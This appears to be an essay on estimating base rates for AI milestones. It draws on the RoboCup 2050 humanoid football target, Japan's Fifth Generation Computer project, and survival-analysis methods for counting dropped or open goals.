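When people set fixed criteria, they tend to write tests that are only moderately beyond current AI. The Winograd challenge took eight years to meet and SimpleBench took two, but these times are weak evidence of how long a goal as broad as McCarthy's takes. A forecaster estimating the time to human-level AI still needs the broad goal on the list. The best way to include it is to calculate the hazard twice, once with common sense counted as met between 2019 and 2026 and once with it still open, and report both results. For this small list, they are 1.9% and 1.2% a year.

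## What can the RoboCup 2050 target tell us before its deadline?

Unlike the goal of common sense, the RoboCup football target has a written criterion and a date. Kitano and Asada (1998) set it out in *The RoboCup Humanoid Challenge as the millennium challenge for advanced robotics*. It requires only that, by the middle of the 21st century, a team of fully autonomous humanoid robots "shall win a soccer game, complying with the official rules of FIFA", against the winners of the most recent World Cup.

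### Why the founders chose such a distant date

The first RoboCup took place in 1997. Hiroaki Kitano, who started the competition, recalled in an interview with RoboCup (2017) that the robots hardly moved, and that five minutes into the game some television crews asked when it would start. The founders knew that nobody could meet the 2050 target soon, and they meant it mainly to drive research. RoboCup's *Objective* compares the target to the Apollo programme and explains that such a goal should be hard enough to require a series of technical breakthroughs.

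The founders also thought the date was realistic. RoboCup's *Media*, a page of answers to common questions, states that "50 years is enough" and lists some precedents. By its dates, 66 years passed between the first powered flight and the moon landing, 50 between the early computer ENIAC and Deep Blue, and 48 between the discovery of DNA's structure and the sequencing of the human genome.

This is a milestone base rate that uses only successes. The three precedents average 55 years, close to the 53 between 1997 and 2050, but the page mentions no technology that people pursued for 50 years without success. Its starting dates are also loose. The Wright brothers were not trying to reach the moon, and Apollo took only eight years from 1961, when President Kennedy committed the United States to a landing. These two errors bias the average in opposite directions, and three examples are too few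 to tell which is larger.

### The roadmap's first three dates

In 2013 RoboCup's trustees complained that progress had been merely incremental, according to Gerndt, Seifert and colleagues (2015), in *Humanoid Robots in Soccer*. The following year the Humanoid League, the RoboCup competition for two-legged robots, drew up a schedule. RoboCup's *Humanoid League Proposed Roadmap* (2014) planned major changes every five years, ending with matches against people under full FIFA rules in 2040. Three of its dates after 2014 have now passed:

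| Year | Main targets | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Artificial grass, white goals and a mostly white ball; 10 m field | New surface, goals and ball on time; field still 9 m |
| 2020 | 20 m field; six players a side; 20-minute halves; one size class; running | No tournament in person; in 2022, still two size classes |
| 2025 | 30 m field; six players a side; 25-minute halves; jumping and heading | Largest robots played three a side on a 14 m field |

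The league was already behind before the pandemic prevented the 2020 tournament. In RoboCup's *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), first written in 2019, the technical committee called it unrealistic to abolish the class for the smallest robots, which attracted more applications than the two larger classes combined. The committee also wrote that the league's robots could not run, because their motors were too weak and the impact of landing would have damaged their gearboxes.

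The committee proposed dropping the dates because research advances through breakthroughs and not at a steady pace. The field would grow once at least three teams had robots that could cross the current field in 20 seconds and kick the ball half its length. The last step, to a pitch of 105 by 70 metres, requires a speed of 3.25 metres per second and a kick of 32.5 metres. Tying growth to performance is a sensible way to run a competition, but without dates we can't use the roadmap to tell whether the league is on schedule.

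In its 2014 roadmap, the league planned 20-metre fields and 20-minute halves for 2020, which allows a rough check on its progress. It reached that field length in August 2026, when teams at a regional RoboCup event in Beijing played on fields of 22 by 14 metres, according to DFKI's *Double victory in Beijing* (2026). The increase took twelve years instead of the expected six. Halves were still shorter than planned, lasting 10 minutes at that event and 15 at a parallel one.

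### Eleven against eleven

On 5 July 2026, at RoboCup in Incheon, South Korea, two full teams of humanoid robots played each other for the first time. B-Human, from Bremen, beat HTWK Robots, from Leipzig, 4–0, as RoboCup's *While the World Watches Soccer, Robots Made History in Incheon* (2026) reports. The 2014 roadmap had planned eleven players a side for 2040, so on that measure the league was 14 years early. On the others it was well short:

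| | Match in Incheon | Roadmap for 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Players a side | 11 | 11 |
| Height of robots | 95 cm | At least 140 cm |
| Field | Scaled down to suit the robots | At least 90 m long, outdoors on grass |
| Length | One half | Two halves of 45 minutes |
| Opponents | Robots | People |

Electronics For You's *RoboCup Advances Autonomous Robot Football* (2026) reports the height and the scaled field, and gives the match length as 45 minutes. The match was an exhibition, and in the official competition, teams in the two larger size divisions had at most five robots on the field.

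Most of the leading teams used robots from one company, Booster Robotics of Beijing. Of the 59 humanoid teams, 38 used them, including the winners of all three divisions (The Next Web, *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup*, 2026). Only five teams had used them a year earlier, according to Liu and Wei's *成功卫冕！中国队夺得2026年RoboCup机器人世界杯冠军* (2026). Kitano suggested in 2017 that a game between people and robots would not be far off once anyone could buy an agile humanoid at a much lower price. That condition has now been partly met, and teams that once spent years getting a robot to walk can work on perception and tactics instead.

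The Middle Division also shows how much depends on software, because all its teams used the same robot model. B-Human still scored an average of 9.2 goals a game and conceded 0.4. DFKI, the research centre that runs B-Human with the University of Bremen, explains in *Germany’s Human Soccer Team Is Out, Bremen’s Robots Are World Champions* (2026) that the team developed its own methods for running, shooting and standing up, while many rivals relied on the manufacturer's.

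### How far the robots are from human players

Large wins over other robots are weak evidence of how the winners would do against people. RoboCup's founders thought chess had worked well as a research problem partly because programs had ratings, which made progress easy to measure. Those ratings could also be compared with human players'. Robot football has no such shared scale, since robots rarely play people.

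A human team beat the winning humanoid team at RoboCup 2025 in Brazil. Alessandra Rossi, a computer scientist and RoboCup trustee who played in the match, said in Robohub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026) that the robots were "surprisingly fast". World Cup winners would be a much harder test than a team like this one.

In June 2025, the founder of Booster Robotics compared the robots' skill to that of five- or six-year-olds and gave their top speed as about one metre per second, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Hosts First Humanoid Robot Soccer Tournament*. At that speed, a robot would take 105 seconds to travel the length of a full pitch, which a professional sprinting at nine metres per second would cover in 12. Some robots have become faster since, and Rossi described them in January 2026 as walking almost fast enough to run.

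Humanoids can already run much faster outside football. One robot averaged about seven metres per second in a half-marathon in Beijing in April 2026. But it did not have to turn sharply, control a ball or stay upright when an opponent ran into it.

Robots in Incheon still had trouble with these parts of the game. A reporter for the Korean newspaper Financial News (2026) saw robots move slowly and fall often. Many got up by themselves, but people had to drag others off the field. Some missed the referee's signal to start or failed to recognise the ball. The robots in the largest class, which are closest to adult size, were less agile than the medium-sized ones.

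The robots also made poor decisions. *UT Austin Villa Finishes Strong at RoboCup 2026*, the University of Texas team's account of finishing fourth of 22, describes a robot that kept trying to pass a free kick to a teammate when it had no teammates on the field. The team's strikers also spent so long lining up shots that defenders had time to block them.

Individual skills are improving faster. In August 2026, Tageblatt's *Studie* (2026) reported that a robot trained in simulation could follow a moving ball, shoot from different directions and score against a human goalkeeper. The 2014 roadmap listed scoring against a human goalkeeper as a challenge for 2030. The robot did this four years early, but it was only a partial success because it happened in an experiment and not in a match.

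### What 29 open years tell us

Before its deadline, the RoboCup goal is neither met nor missed, so it counts as right-censored in a base rate, like the household robot goal. If it dates from 1997, it has 29 years of exposure by 2026.

Suppose that a forecaster is choosing between two constant hazards for goals of this kind, 1 in 30 per year and 1 in 100. The chance that a goal is still open after 29 years is:

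- exp(−29/30) = 0.38 if the hazard is 1 in 30
- exp(−29/100) = 0.75 if the hazard is 1 in 100

The second number is about twice the first, so the 29 open years double the odds in favour of the lower hazard. A forecaster who initially thought the two hazards equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of 66%. This is weak evidence, because a goal can easily stay open for 29 years under either hazard. A single goal would have to stay open for 128 years to shift the odds by a factor of 20, so forecasters need to pool several open goals to learn much sooner.

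Changing the start date makes little difference. Counting from 2002, when the first humanoid competition took place, gives 24 years of exposure and a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.

Assuming a constant hazard matters more, as it did for the household robot. If there was no real chance of meeting the target before 2017, when Kitano said that humanoids could not yet run freely or jump, only nine years count and the factor falls to 1.2. A list that dates chess from 1950 should still count all 29 years for RoboCup.

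### Was 2050 a good forecast?

The 2050 deadline does not imply a particular hazard, because that depends on how confident the founders were of meeting it. A constant hazard from 1997 would have to be 1.3% a year to give a 50% chance of success by 2050, and 4.3% a year to give a 90% chance. The founders gave no probability and chose the date largely to motivate researchers, so missing it would not show that they had misjudged the difficulty.

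An annual hazard of 1 in 30 gives a 55% chance of meeting the deadline in the 24 years from 2026 to 2050, while a hazard of 1 in 100 gives a 21% chance.

Actual progress is more useful for judging the date, but it can be extrapolated in different ways. The longest field in the league's regular matches grew from 9 metres in 2014 to 22 metres in 2026. It will reach 105 metres, the length of a full pitch, in about 2103 if it keeps growing by the same number of metres each year, or in about 2047 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. Robots that can play on a full pitch would still have to beat the best human team.

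The number of robot generations left before 2050 is another rough guide. Gerndt and colleagues estimated in 2015 that each generation takes three to five years to develop and mature. At that pace, five to eight would remain. The pace may now be faster, since Rossi expects that a leading robot could be out of date within a year or two.

The 2050 target looks optimistic because the 2020 and 2025 steps were missed, but cheaper robots and rapid progress over the past two years make it more plausible than it was in 2017.

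The eventual result could settle whether the deadline was right and still say little about the hazard. The table shows how four outcomes would affect a forecaster who started in 1997 with even odds on the two hazards:

| Outcome | Deadline met? | Odds between the two hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Robots win in 2035 | Yes | 1.4 to 1 for 1 in 30 |
| Robots win in 2050 | Yes | About even |
| Robots win in 2051 | No | About even |
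| Goal still open at the end of 2050 | No | 3.4 to 1 for 1 in 100 |

The founders' date would look remarkably accurate if robots won in 2050 and wrong if they won a year later. Either result would add almost the same data point to a base rate for AI goals, because the goal would have taken a little over 50 years in both cases.

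## Did the Fifth Generation project fail, or did only the programme end?

Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project had many goals, and it fell short of many of them before it closed more than thirty years ago. Researchers elsewhere later met several of these goals, so a list of AI goals that recorded the project as a single failure would leave out those later successes.

### What the project set out to do

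Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation plan at a conference in October 1981. People usually grouped earlier computers into four generations by their components, from vacuum tubes to large integrated circuits. The fifth would also differ in how it worked. Tokyo Weekender explains that earlier computers carried out exact instructions from programmers, while the new ones would infer what people meant, reason from a large store of knowledge and communicate in natural language. The plan also covered speech and images.

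A new research institute, ICOT, began work in April 1982. It based the whole project on *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Given a list of people and their parents, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the program can find anybody's grandparents without instructions on how to search. ICOT measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule.

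ICOT wanted about a thousand processors to share this work. That was awkward in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language. When a rule leads to a dead end, a Prolog program goes back and tries another, which is hard to coordinate across many processors. ICOT therefore moved to a new language, KL1, in which a program commits to one rule and never goes back. Koichi Furukawa, whose summary of the project appears in Kahaner (1993), *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, considered the language at the core of KL1 the most important achievement behind the project's success.

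The plan was for three years of work on basic technologies, four on subsystems and three on a complete prototype. MITI added a year, so the main programme ran until March 1993. It cost about 8 billion yen in the first stage, 22 billion in the second and 25 billion in the third. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total at 54.15 billion yen, or $417 million. *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (Uchida, 1994) reports that at the programme's height in 1991, 90 people worked at ICOT and another 500 at its contractors.

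### The targets and the results

The 1981 plan contained 27 projects, most of them with numerical targets and dates. Gaines went through them in 1984 in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*. The table compares the main ones with what ICOT had when the programme closed, based mostly on the official final evaluation of March 1993.

| Target in the 1981 plan | Result at the close |
|---|---|
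| 100 million to 1 billion inferences per second | 156 million at peak |
| A prototype with about 1,000 processors | Over 1,000 across five models, with 512 in the largest |
| Translation with a 100,000-word vocabulary, 90% accuracy and at most 30% of the cost of human translation | Tools for processing Japanese, but no general translator |
| Question answering with 5,000 words and 10,000 rules | Specialised systems, including one for legal reasoning |
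| A typewriter that takes dictation, with a 10,000-word vocabulary | Dropped partway through |
| A store of 100,000 images that finds any one in 0.1 seconds | Dropped partway through |
| Go at amateur first dan, the level of a good club player | A program that played, with no grade reported |

ICOT did best on speed. Its fastest machine performed about 100 times as many inferences per second as a large general-purpose computer. The number of processors had grown quickly from the 64 that the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported three years before the programme ended. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, agreed that ICOT had exceeded its speed target, but warned that "these LIPS [logical inferences per second] may not quite be the original LIPS". One likely reason is that an inference in KL1 involves less work than one in Prolog, because a KL1 program never has to backtrack.

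The results on speech and images were much worse. The official evaluators explained that treating speech and images as knowledge, and not just as numerical data, turned out to require a huge amount of organised background knowledge. From the middle of the project, ICOT concentrated on natural language and knowledge representation, and it never built the planned interface. The evaluators added that Japanese companies had also worked hard on machine translation, expecting practical systems fairly soon, but had found that these worked only within restricted subjects.

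Gaines had not expected this. In 1984 he considered the targets for translation, question answering and speech "not very demanding" given the state of the art. That was a reasonable view of speech at the time, since an American programme had comfortably reached a 1,000-word vocabulary with less than 10% error by 1976. But going from 1,000 words in a restricted subject to 10,000 words of ordinary dictation was much harder than it looked. A British market report made the same mistake in 1986 when it predicted a boom in "talk-writers". Language Industry Monitor's *Did Ovum get it right?* (1992) pointed out that offices still did not have them.

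### The two verdicts

The New York Times called the project a failure in June 1992, in a story that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The story reported that ICOT had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The industry had changed direction since 1982, while ICOT had kept to its plan. Hewitt (2009) likewise writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* that MITI's strategy backfired because Japanese companies refused to turn ICOT's hardware into products. MITI's assessment committee thought highly of the results as research, but judged them too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years.

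Many computer scientists were much more positive. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) argues that the project succeeded technically and trained a generation of researchers in fields where Japan had been weak. About 30 people who worked on the project moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. ICOT's theorem prover ran more than 200 times faster on 256 processors, and it settled some open problems in algebra. ICOT also wrote a complete operating system in KL1, although many people had thought logic unsuitable for writing one.

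Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, offers a useful way to see why these verdicts differ. Bibel describes four ways of judging the project:

- An accountant would take the 1981 plan as a checklist and count the targets met.
- A journalist would compare the results with what the public had expected.
- An economist would look for economic impact, which was close to zero in 1992, and would have to call the project a total failure.
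- A scientist would ask how the world differed from one in which the project had never happened.

Bibel chose the scientist's way and called the project an outstanding success. He thought the accountant's way rather meaningless for basic research on this scale. But a base rate requires the accountant's way, because it measures how often projects meet their targets, and a project can miss its targets even if it does a lot of good.

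Whether the project failed depends on which targets count. Bibel thought that ICOT had met all its core milestones and that the public had mistaken a broad vision of knowledge engineering for the project's final targets. Furukawa's summary offers some support for this, since the goals it lists are a set of technologies and a prototype with a thousand processors and a certain speed, with no mention of speech or translation. Gaines also thought that applications such as translation were probably best regarded as test cases for the underlying technology. But the official evaluators listed the speech and image interface among the original goals, and the plan set numerical targets for these applications. Leaving them out afterwards would be a form of survivorship bias within a single project.

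The reviewers' praise should also be discounted somewhat, because ICOT had invited them and most worked on logic programming themselves. Shapiro (1992), whose own language had influenced KL1, joked that a "Logic Programming Mafia" had stood up one after another at the evaluation workshop to urge MITI officials to keep ICOT open. Their criticism is more informative. Shapiro wrote that ICOT had reached its technological goals, but that its applications had shown only that the approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. In *Report on FGCS Project*, Gallaire, who had run a European laboratory with similar aims, did not dispute the scientific success but was disappointed to see so little use.

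### What happened to the machines

Cheap, ordinary computers were already undermining the case for special ones. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, pointed out that the latest Prolog compilers, running on $5,000 workstations, performed about as well as the single-user Prolog machines ICOT had designed earlier in the project. He still concluded that Japan could be truly proud of the project.

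MITI then paid for a smaller project, from April 1993 to March 1995, to move ICOT's software onto standard machines. Its results show how quickly the advantage of special hardware had gone. Uchida reports that the new version of KL1 reached 3.7 million inferences per second on a workstation from the American company DEC. ICOT's two fastest machines had averaged 0.3 million and 0.6 million for each processor. One commercial processor could therefore do the work of about six to twelve of ICOT's. (The comparison is rough, because the figures for ICOT's machines are peak speeds and the programs used for testing may have differed.)

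ICOT's research centre was due to close when the follow-on project ended. Its two fastest machines are now in Tokyo's National Science Museum, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. Prolog and programs that check proofs by formal logic are still in use, but they run on ordinary processors. No major manufacturer is trying to establish computers built for a logic language as the standard machines for AI.

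ICOT's bet on parallel computing turned out much better. According to the official evaluators, large-scale parallel processing had seemed an extremely risky dream in 1982, but by 1993 many people expected it to dominate the next era of computing. AI models now run on thousands of processors at once, but those processors mostly multiply large arrays of numbers, the regular kind of calculation that ICOT was trying to get away from.

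### What happened to the functions

Other researchers later built systems that did what ICOT had wanted its computers to do, mostly by learning from large amounts of data instead of reasoning from hand-written rules.

The American company Dragon Systems began selling a large-vocabulary dictation program in 1990, but users had to pause between words. In 1997 it released one for continuous English speech, with a vocabulary of more than 20,000 words. The 1997 program used statistical models of which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Similar products for Japanese came out soon afterwards.

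Go programs reached amateur first dan by about 2009. They chose moves by playing out many partly random games from the current position and seeing which moves won most often.

The translation target is harder to date because the plan did not define 90% accuracy. Machine translation improved sharply when Google and others switched to neural networks in 2016, and large language models were producing good translations between Japanese and English by 2023. The target was probably met between those years.

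IBM's Watson beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it was built for short factual questions. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was the first widely used system that could answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary conversation.

The image target is too unclear to grade in the same way because it covered both storing and retrieving pictures, which soon became easy, and analysing their contents, which took much longer.

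### The American and British programmes

The United States and Britain responded to Japan's announcement with their own programmes. The US Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and spent about $1 billion on chips, computer architecture and AI software. One aim was a military vehicle that could find its own way across country. The programme ended without a vehicle that armies could use, but in 2005 several driverless vehicles completed a desert course of about 130 miles in a race organised by DARPA, the agency that had run the programme.

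Britain's Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990, supported research across information technology rather than focusing on a single architecture. One of its large demonstration projects was a speech-operated word processor, which did not lead to a successful product either. British offices got dictation software in the late 1990s, at about the same time as offices elsewhere.

Special hardware for AI did no better in the United States than in Japan. American companies built computers to run LISP, the main language of American AI research. Clark notes that these computers failed because general-purpose machines could soon run LISP as fast, or nearly as fast.

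In Japan, the United States and Britain, the programmes closed, the functions arrived years later, and the special machines disappeared. But these cases are not independent, because the American and British programmes were reactions to the Japanese one, and all three depended on the same optimism about AI in the early 1980s. A machine that takes dictation should also be counted only once in a base rate, even though both Japan and Britain paid for work on it.

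### Capability goals and method goals

A *capability goal* specifies what a machine should be able to do, such as translating a technical article. Anybody can meet it by any means, so it can outlive the programme that set it. A *method goal* specifies how the machine should work, such as by logical inference on specially designed processors. If people find a better way to do the same job, they have little reason to keep pursuing the method goal, and it may lapse for good. Someone compiling a list of AI goals can tell the two kinds apart by asking whether success by a completely different method would count.

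The Fifth Generation project had goals of both kinds, and they had very different outcomes:

| Goal posed in 1981 | Kind | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Perform 100 million inferences per second | Method | Met by 1992, after 11 years |
| Make logic machines the standard for AI | Method | Lapsed in the mid-1990s |
| Take dictation with a 10,000-word vocabulary | Capability | Met in about 1997, after 16 years |
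| Play Go at amateur first dan | Capability | Met by about 2009, after 28 years |
| Translate cheaply with 90% accuracy | Capability | Met between 2016 and 2023, after 35 to 42 years |
| Answer questions on almost any subject | Capability | Met in 2022, after 41 years |

The first entry shows why a project's own milestones can mislead a forecaster. ICOT set a target for inferences per second because it expected faster inference to make computers more intelligent. It met the target while all four capabilities were still out of reach, and the systems that later provided them owed almost nothing to ICOT.

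The question-answering target is also partly a method goal, because in addition to a capability (a vocabulary of 5,000 words) it specifies how the system should work, using 10,000 inference rules. ChatGPT has no such list of rules, so a strict reader could say that nobody has met the original target. The table uses the plan's broader aim of a general information service, because that is what people wanted the rules for.

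Closing the record when the programme ended would badly distort a base rate. At the end of 1992, the four capability goals had been open for 11 years each, or 44 goal-years in all, and nobody had met any of them, so the estimated hazard would have been zero. By 2026 researchers had met all four in about 124 goal-years, which gives 3.2% a year, higher than the 2.1% for chess and Go. Even if the hazard had been 3.2% from the start, the chance of no successes in the first 44 goal-years would have been about one in four, so the 1992 record was only weak evidence that the goals were unusually hard.

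Four goals are too few for a precise estimate, and they were not independent, since large language models provided both question answering and much of the improvement in translation. The Go target also overlaps with the entry that runs from Zobrist's program to AlphaGo. But the four goals come from an inception cohort, so they are a better sample than a list of achievements.

The method goals are harder to follow because researchers may return to a method they seemed to have given up. In 1984 Gaines described neural networks and learning machines as an approach that AI researchers had oversold in the 1960s and then largely abandoned in favour of encoding human expertise. Neural networks later provided most of the functions that the Fifth Generation project had wanted, and researchers came to neglect encoding expertise by hand. A compiler who records that a method goal has lapsed should therefore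 give the date and be ready to reopen the entry. How many years of exposure to count in the meantime depends on how the list treats dropped goals.

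## How should a dropped goal be counted?

Suppose that researchers posed ten goals 40 years ago. They met five of them, after 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28 years, an average of 20. They dropped the other five after ten years each, and nobody has met those since. Someone working out a base rate could do any of four things with the dropped goals:

- Leave them out. Five achievements in 100 goal-years give a hazard of 1/20 a year.
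- Censor them on the day researchers dropped them. Each adds ten years of exposure, so the hazard is 5/150, or 1/30.
- Censor them today. Each adds 40 years, so the hazard is 5/300, or 1/60.
- Assume that nobody would ever achieve them. The cure fraction is then one half, and the other goals have a mean duration of 20 years.

These choices lead to very different forecasts, here assuming that any achievable goal has a constant hazard:

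| Dropped goals | Chance of meeting a new goal within 20 years | Chance of meeting a 40-year-old open goal in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 63% | 63% |
| Censored when dropped | 49% | 49% |
| Censored today | 28% | 28% |
| Never achievable | 32% | 8% |

The last two rows give nearly the same prediction for a new goal but different predictions for an old one. If half of all goals are impossible, 88% of those still open after 40 years are impossible, so a long wait lowers the estimated chance that a goal will ever be met. With a single constant hazard, the wait does not change that estimate.

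Excluding dropped goals brings back survivorship bias. The compiler should exclude only entries that never belonged on the list, such as duplicates or goals that nobody could grade, and should identify them without considering whether researchers met them.

### Why researchers stopped

Censoring a goal when researchers drop it assumes that it was no harder than other goals of its age. The Kaplan-Meier estimator relies on the same assumption. Kaplan and Meier made it for most of *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*, but warned that it "deserves careful scrutiny". The assumption fails under *informative censoring*, where researchers drop a goal for reasons related to its difficulty. Lindqvist (2006) gives an engineering example in *Competing Risks*. Maintenance crews replace parts that look likely to fail, so those parts would probably have failed sooner than average.

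Researchers who stop for lack of progress instead drop the goals that look furthest from success, so the hazard of 1/30 is too high. Slud and Rubinstein (1983), in *Dependent competing risks and summary survival curves*, calculated how large this sort of error can be for an imagined population of five equal groups with death rates from 1 to 5. The groups with the lowest death rates left observation fastest, and about 63% of people left before dying. When 40% of the population would really have been alive, the Kaplan-Meier estimate was 32%. When the true share was 20%, the estimate was 9%. A list of AI goals would have the same problem if researchers dropped the hardest goals soonest, and the error would be worst for the long durations that matter most in forecasting. However, Slud and Rubinstein found large errors only when many cases left early and leaving was strongly linked to the death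 rate.

Lack of money is a better reason to censor a goal at the drop date. A recession or a change of government can end a programme whatever its prospects. But funders also tend to cut the projects that are going worst, so the compiler should check what else lost funding at the time. Lack of progress is a more likely explanation if the funder ended one project and expanded the rest than if it cut its whole budget by a third, which probably had little to do with any one goal.

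When researchers drop a goal because they have found a better route, how to count it depends on whether the goal was a capability or a method. OpenAI closed its robotics team partly because other research offered faster progress towards its larger aim, but other groups kept working on household robots. A capability goal like this is still open and should be censored at today's date. A method goal that has lapsed, such as making logic machines the standard for AI, is usually best treated as permanently unmet, even if it is technically possible.

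Censoring at today's date suits most dropped capability goals, but the compiler has to check whether others met the goal after the original programme dropped it, as happened with several Fifth Generation targets. Without that check, goals that have already been met keep adding exposure time and are never counted as successes, so the estimated hazard is too low.

### Competing risks

Meeting a goal and dropping it are *competing risks*, which are events where we can observe only the one that happens first. Rodríguez (2001), in *Competing Risks*, gives the example of women with a contraceptive coil, who may become pregnant, lose the coil, or have it removed for medical or personal reasons. If a woman has the coil removed after a year, nobody can observe how long it would have worked. Similarly, nobody can observe how long a dropped goal would have taken if researchers had carried on.

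Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that more data of the same kind cannot solve this problem. When risks are dependent, the cases that end one way would have had unusual outcomes otherwise. For any record that dependent risks produce, there is a set of independent risks that would produce exactly the same record. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still be wrong.

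The ten invented goals show why. Perhaps all ten were equally hard, and a funder picked five at random to cut. Without the cut, those five would have taken about 20 years, like the others. Or perhaps five were impossible, and researchers had worked out which ones by the tenth year. Either way, the record contains the same five achievements and five dropped goals.

The resulting error can be large. In an invented example, Tsiatis considers animals exposed to two related causes of death. If the first were the only cause, 61% of the animals would survive to age 5, in arbitrary units. Someone who wrongly assumed the causes were independent would estimate 47% if they were weakly linked and 17% if they were strongly linked.

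Some uses of the record don't depend on the assumption. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* explains that analysts can treat a competing event as censoring when they estimate a hazard, but that they can't use the result to answer "what if" questions. The figure of 1/30 therefore correctly describes how often researchers met goals they were still pursuing. It is doubtful only as an estimate of what would have happened to the dropped goals.

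A forecaster may not need to know that to estimate the chance that researchers will meet a new goal before they drop it. The estimate can use both hazards, each 1/30 in this example. The chance is 37% within 20 years and never exceeds 50% over any period. The 49% in the table is higher because it assumes that nobody drops the goal. Human-level AI may be unlikely to be dropped, since many well-funded companies are pursuing it, so the harder "what if" question is the relevant one for that goal.

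Lindqvist also describes a result that limits the possible answers. Suppose that in a much larger record, whatever the age of the goals, researchers each year meet 1 in 30 of those they are pursuing and drop another 1 in 30. If the hazard would be constant if no goals were dropped, it must be at least 1/30 and below 1/15. It cannot be lower than 1/30 because no goals have been dropped at the start, so the hazard observed then applies to every goal. A long-run figure such as 1/60 is possible only if the hazard falls with age, as it would if the dropped goals were harder than the rest.

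### Reporting a range

Since the record can't show what would have happened to the dropped goals, an honest estimate is a range. The widest one comes from A. V. Peterson, who published it in 1976. For any age t:

share met by age t ≤ true share ≤ share met or dropped by age t

The true share is the share of goals that researchers would have met by that age if they had dropped none. By year 20 of the example, they had met three goals and dropped five, so the true share is between 30%, if they would have met none of the dropped goals by then, and 80%, if they would have met all five. Willems, Beyhum and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Bounds for the regression parameters in dependently censored survival models*, note that Peterson's bounds are usually too wide to be informative, although they are the best that the data alone allow.

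Slud and Rubinstein narrow the range with one extra assumption. The analyst chooses limits for a single ratio, which in this case is the hazard of dropped goals divided by the hazard of goals of the same age that researchers kept. For the ten goals, the results are:

| Hazard of dropped goals, compared with kept ones | Share met within 20 years |
|---|---|
| Zero | 30% |
| Half | 50% |
| The same | 60% |
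| Double | 70% |
| Unlimited | 80% |

In the row for half the hazard, a dropped goal has half the odds of success of a kept one. At year 12, researchers met one of the five goals they had kept, so the odds were 1 to 4 for a kept goal and 0.5 to 4 for a dropped one, which leaves a 4/4.5 chance that the dropped goal was still open. The same calculation gives 3/3.5 at year 16 and 2/2.5 at year 20. The product of the three fractions is 61%, so about three of the five dropped goals would still be open. Two of the kept goals were open too, so about half of the ten would have been met.

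If the hazards are the same, the method gives the Kaplan-Meier estimate. In this example it is 60%, exactly as if the dropped goals had been left out, because researchers dropped all of them before the first success. (The constant hazard of 1/30 gave only 49% because it spreads the chance of success evenly over all ages, including the first ten years.)

Dropped AI goals were probably no easier than the ones researchers kept, which usually rules out the last two rows. Someone compiling the data could then report a range of 30% to 60%, equivalent to a hazard of 1/60 to 1/30.

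In real data, a modest assumption can narrow the range a lot. Slud and Rubinstein studied 167 men with prostate cancer who had died of heart attacks, strokes or blood clots in the lung. They estimated what share would have avoided a fatal heart attack for 51 months if it had been the only risk. Peterson's bounds were 17% and 43%. Assuming the ratio was between one half and two narrowed the range to between 26% and 36%.

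Recording why researchers dropped each goal also helps. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* notes that independence is untestable, but more plausible among cases with similar recorded characteristics. A compiler could, for example, treat goals lost to general budget cuts as censored at the drop date, and apply the wide bounds only to goals dropped for lack of progress. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) shows that such characteristics can even make the true durations recoverable if they affect the hazard in certain assumed ways, but even a hundred goals would be too little data to rely on this.

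### Cure models

A *cure model* allows for cases that would never end, however long they were observed. The idea goes back to J. W. Boag, who in 1949 analysed the survival of 121 women with breast cancer. According to *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024), Boag assumed that treatment had permanently cured some patients and that the others' survival times followed a standard curve. In the paper's own analysis of Boag's data, the survival curve levels off at about 30% (95% confidence interval 19% to 48%).

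*A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) credits the standard version of the model to Boag and to Joseph Berkson and Robert Gage, who published their work in 1952. If c is the cure fraction, the share of goals still open at age t is:

S(t) = c + (1 − c) × Sₐ(t)

where Sₐ(t) is the share of *achievable* goals still open at that age. The curve falls towards c and then stays there.

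The difficulty is that a low hazard can produce nearly the same curve for decades. The table compares a hazard of 1/60 for every goal with a mixture in which half the goals are impossible and the rest have a hazard of 1/20:

| Age of goals | Still open, low hazard | Still open, half impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 72% | 68% |
| 40 years | 51% | 57% |
| 70 years | 31% | 52% |
| 100 years | 19% | 50% |

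The difference is six percentage points at 40 years, far too small to detect with ten goals, but over 30 points by 100 years.

Vernon Farewell, who helped develop these models, recommended examining the likelihood function, which measures how well each combination of values fits the data, in *Mixture models in survival analysis: Are they worth the risk?* (1986). For the ten goals, if the dropped ones count as open until today, the low hazard fits about 2.2 times as well as the mixture. This is very weak evidence, and it assumes a constant hazard. A model with a rising hazard would favour the mixture, because researchers met five goals between years 12 and 28 and then none for 12 years.

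Ross Maller and Xian Zhou worked out in the 1990s when a cure fraction can be estimated. Follow-up must last at least as long as the slowest achievable case. Otherwise, we can't tell from the data whether a goal still open at the end is impossible or just slow.

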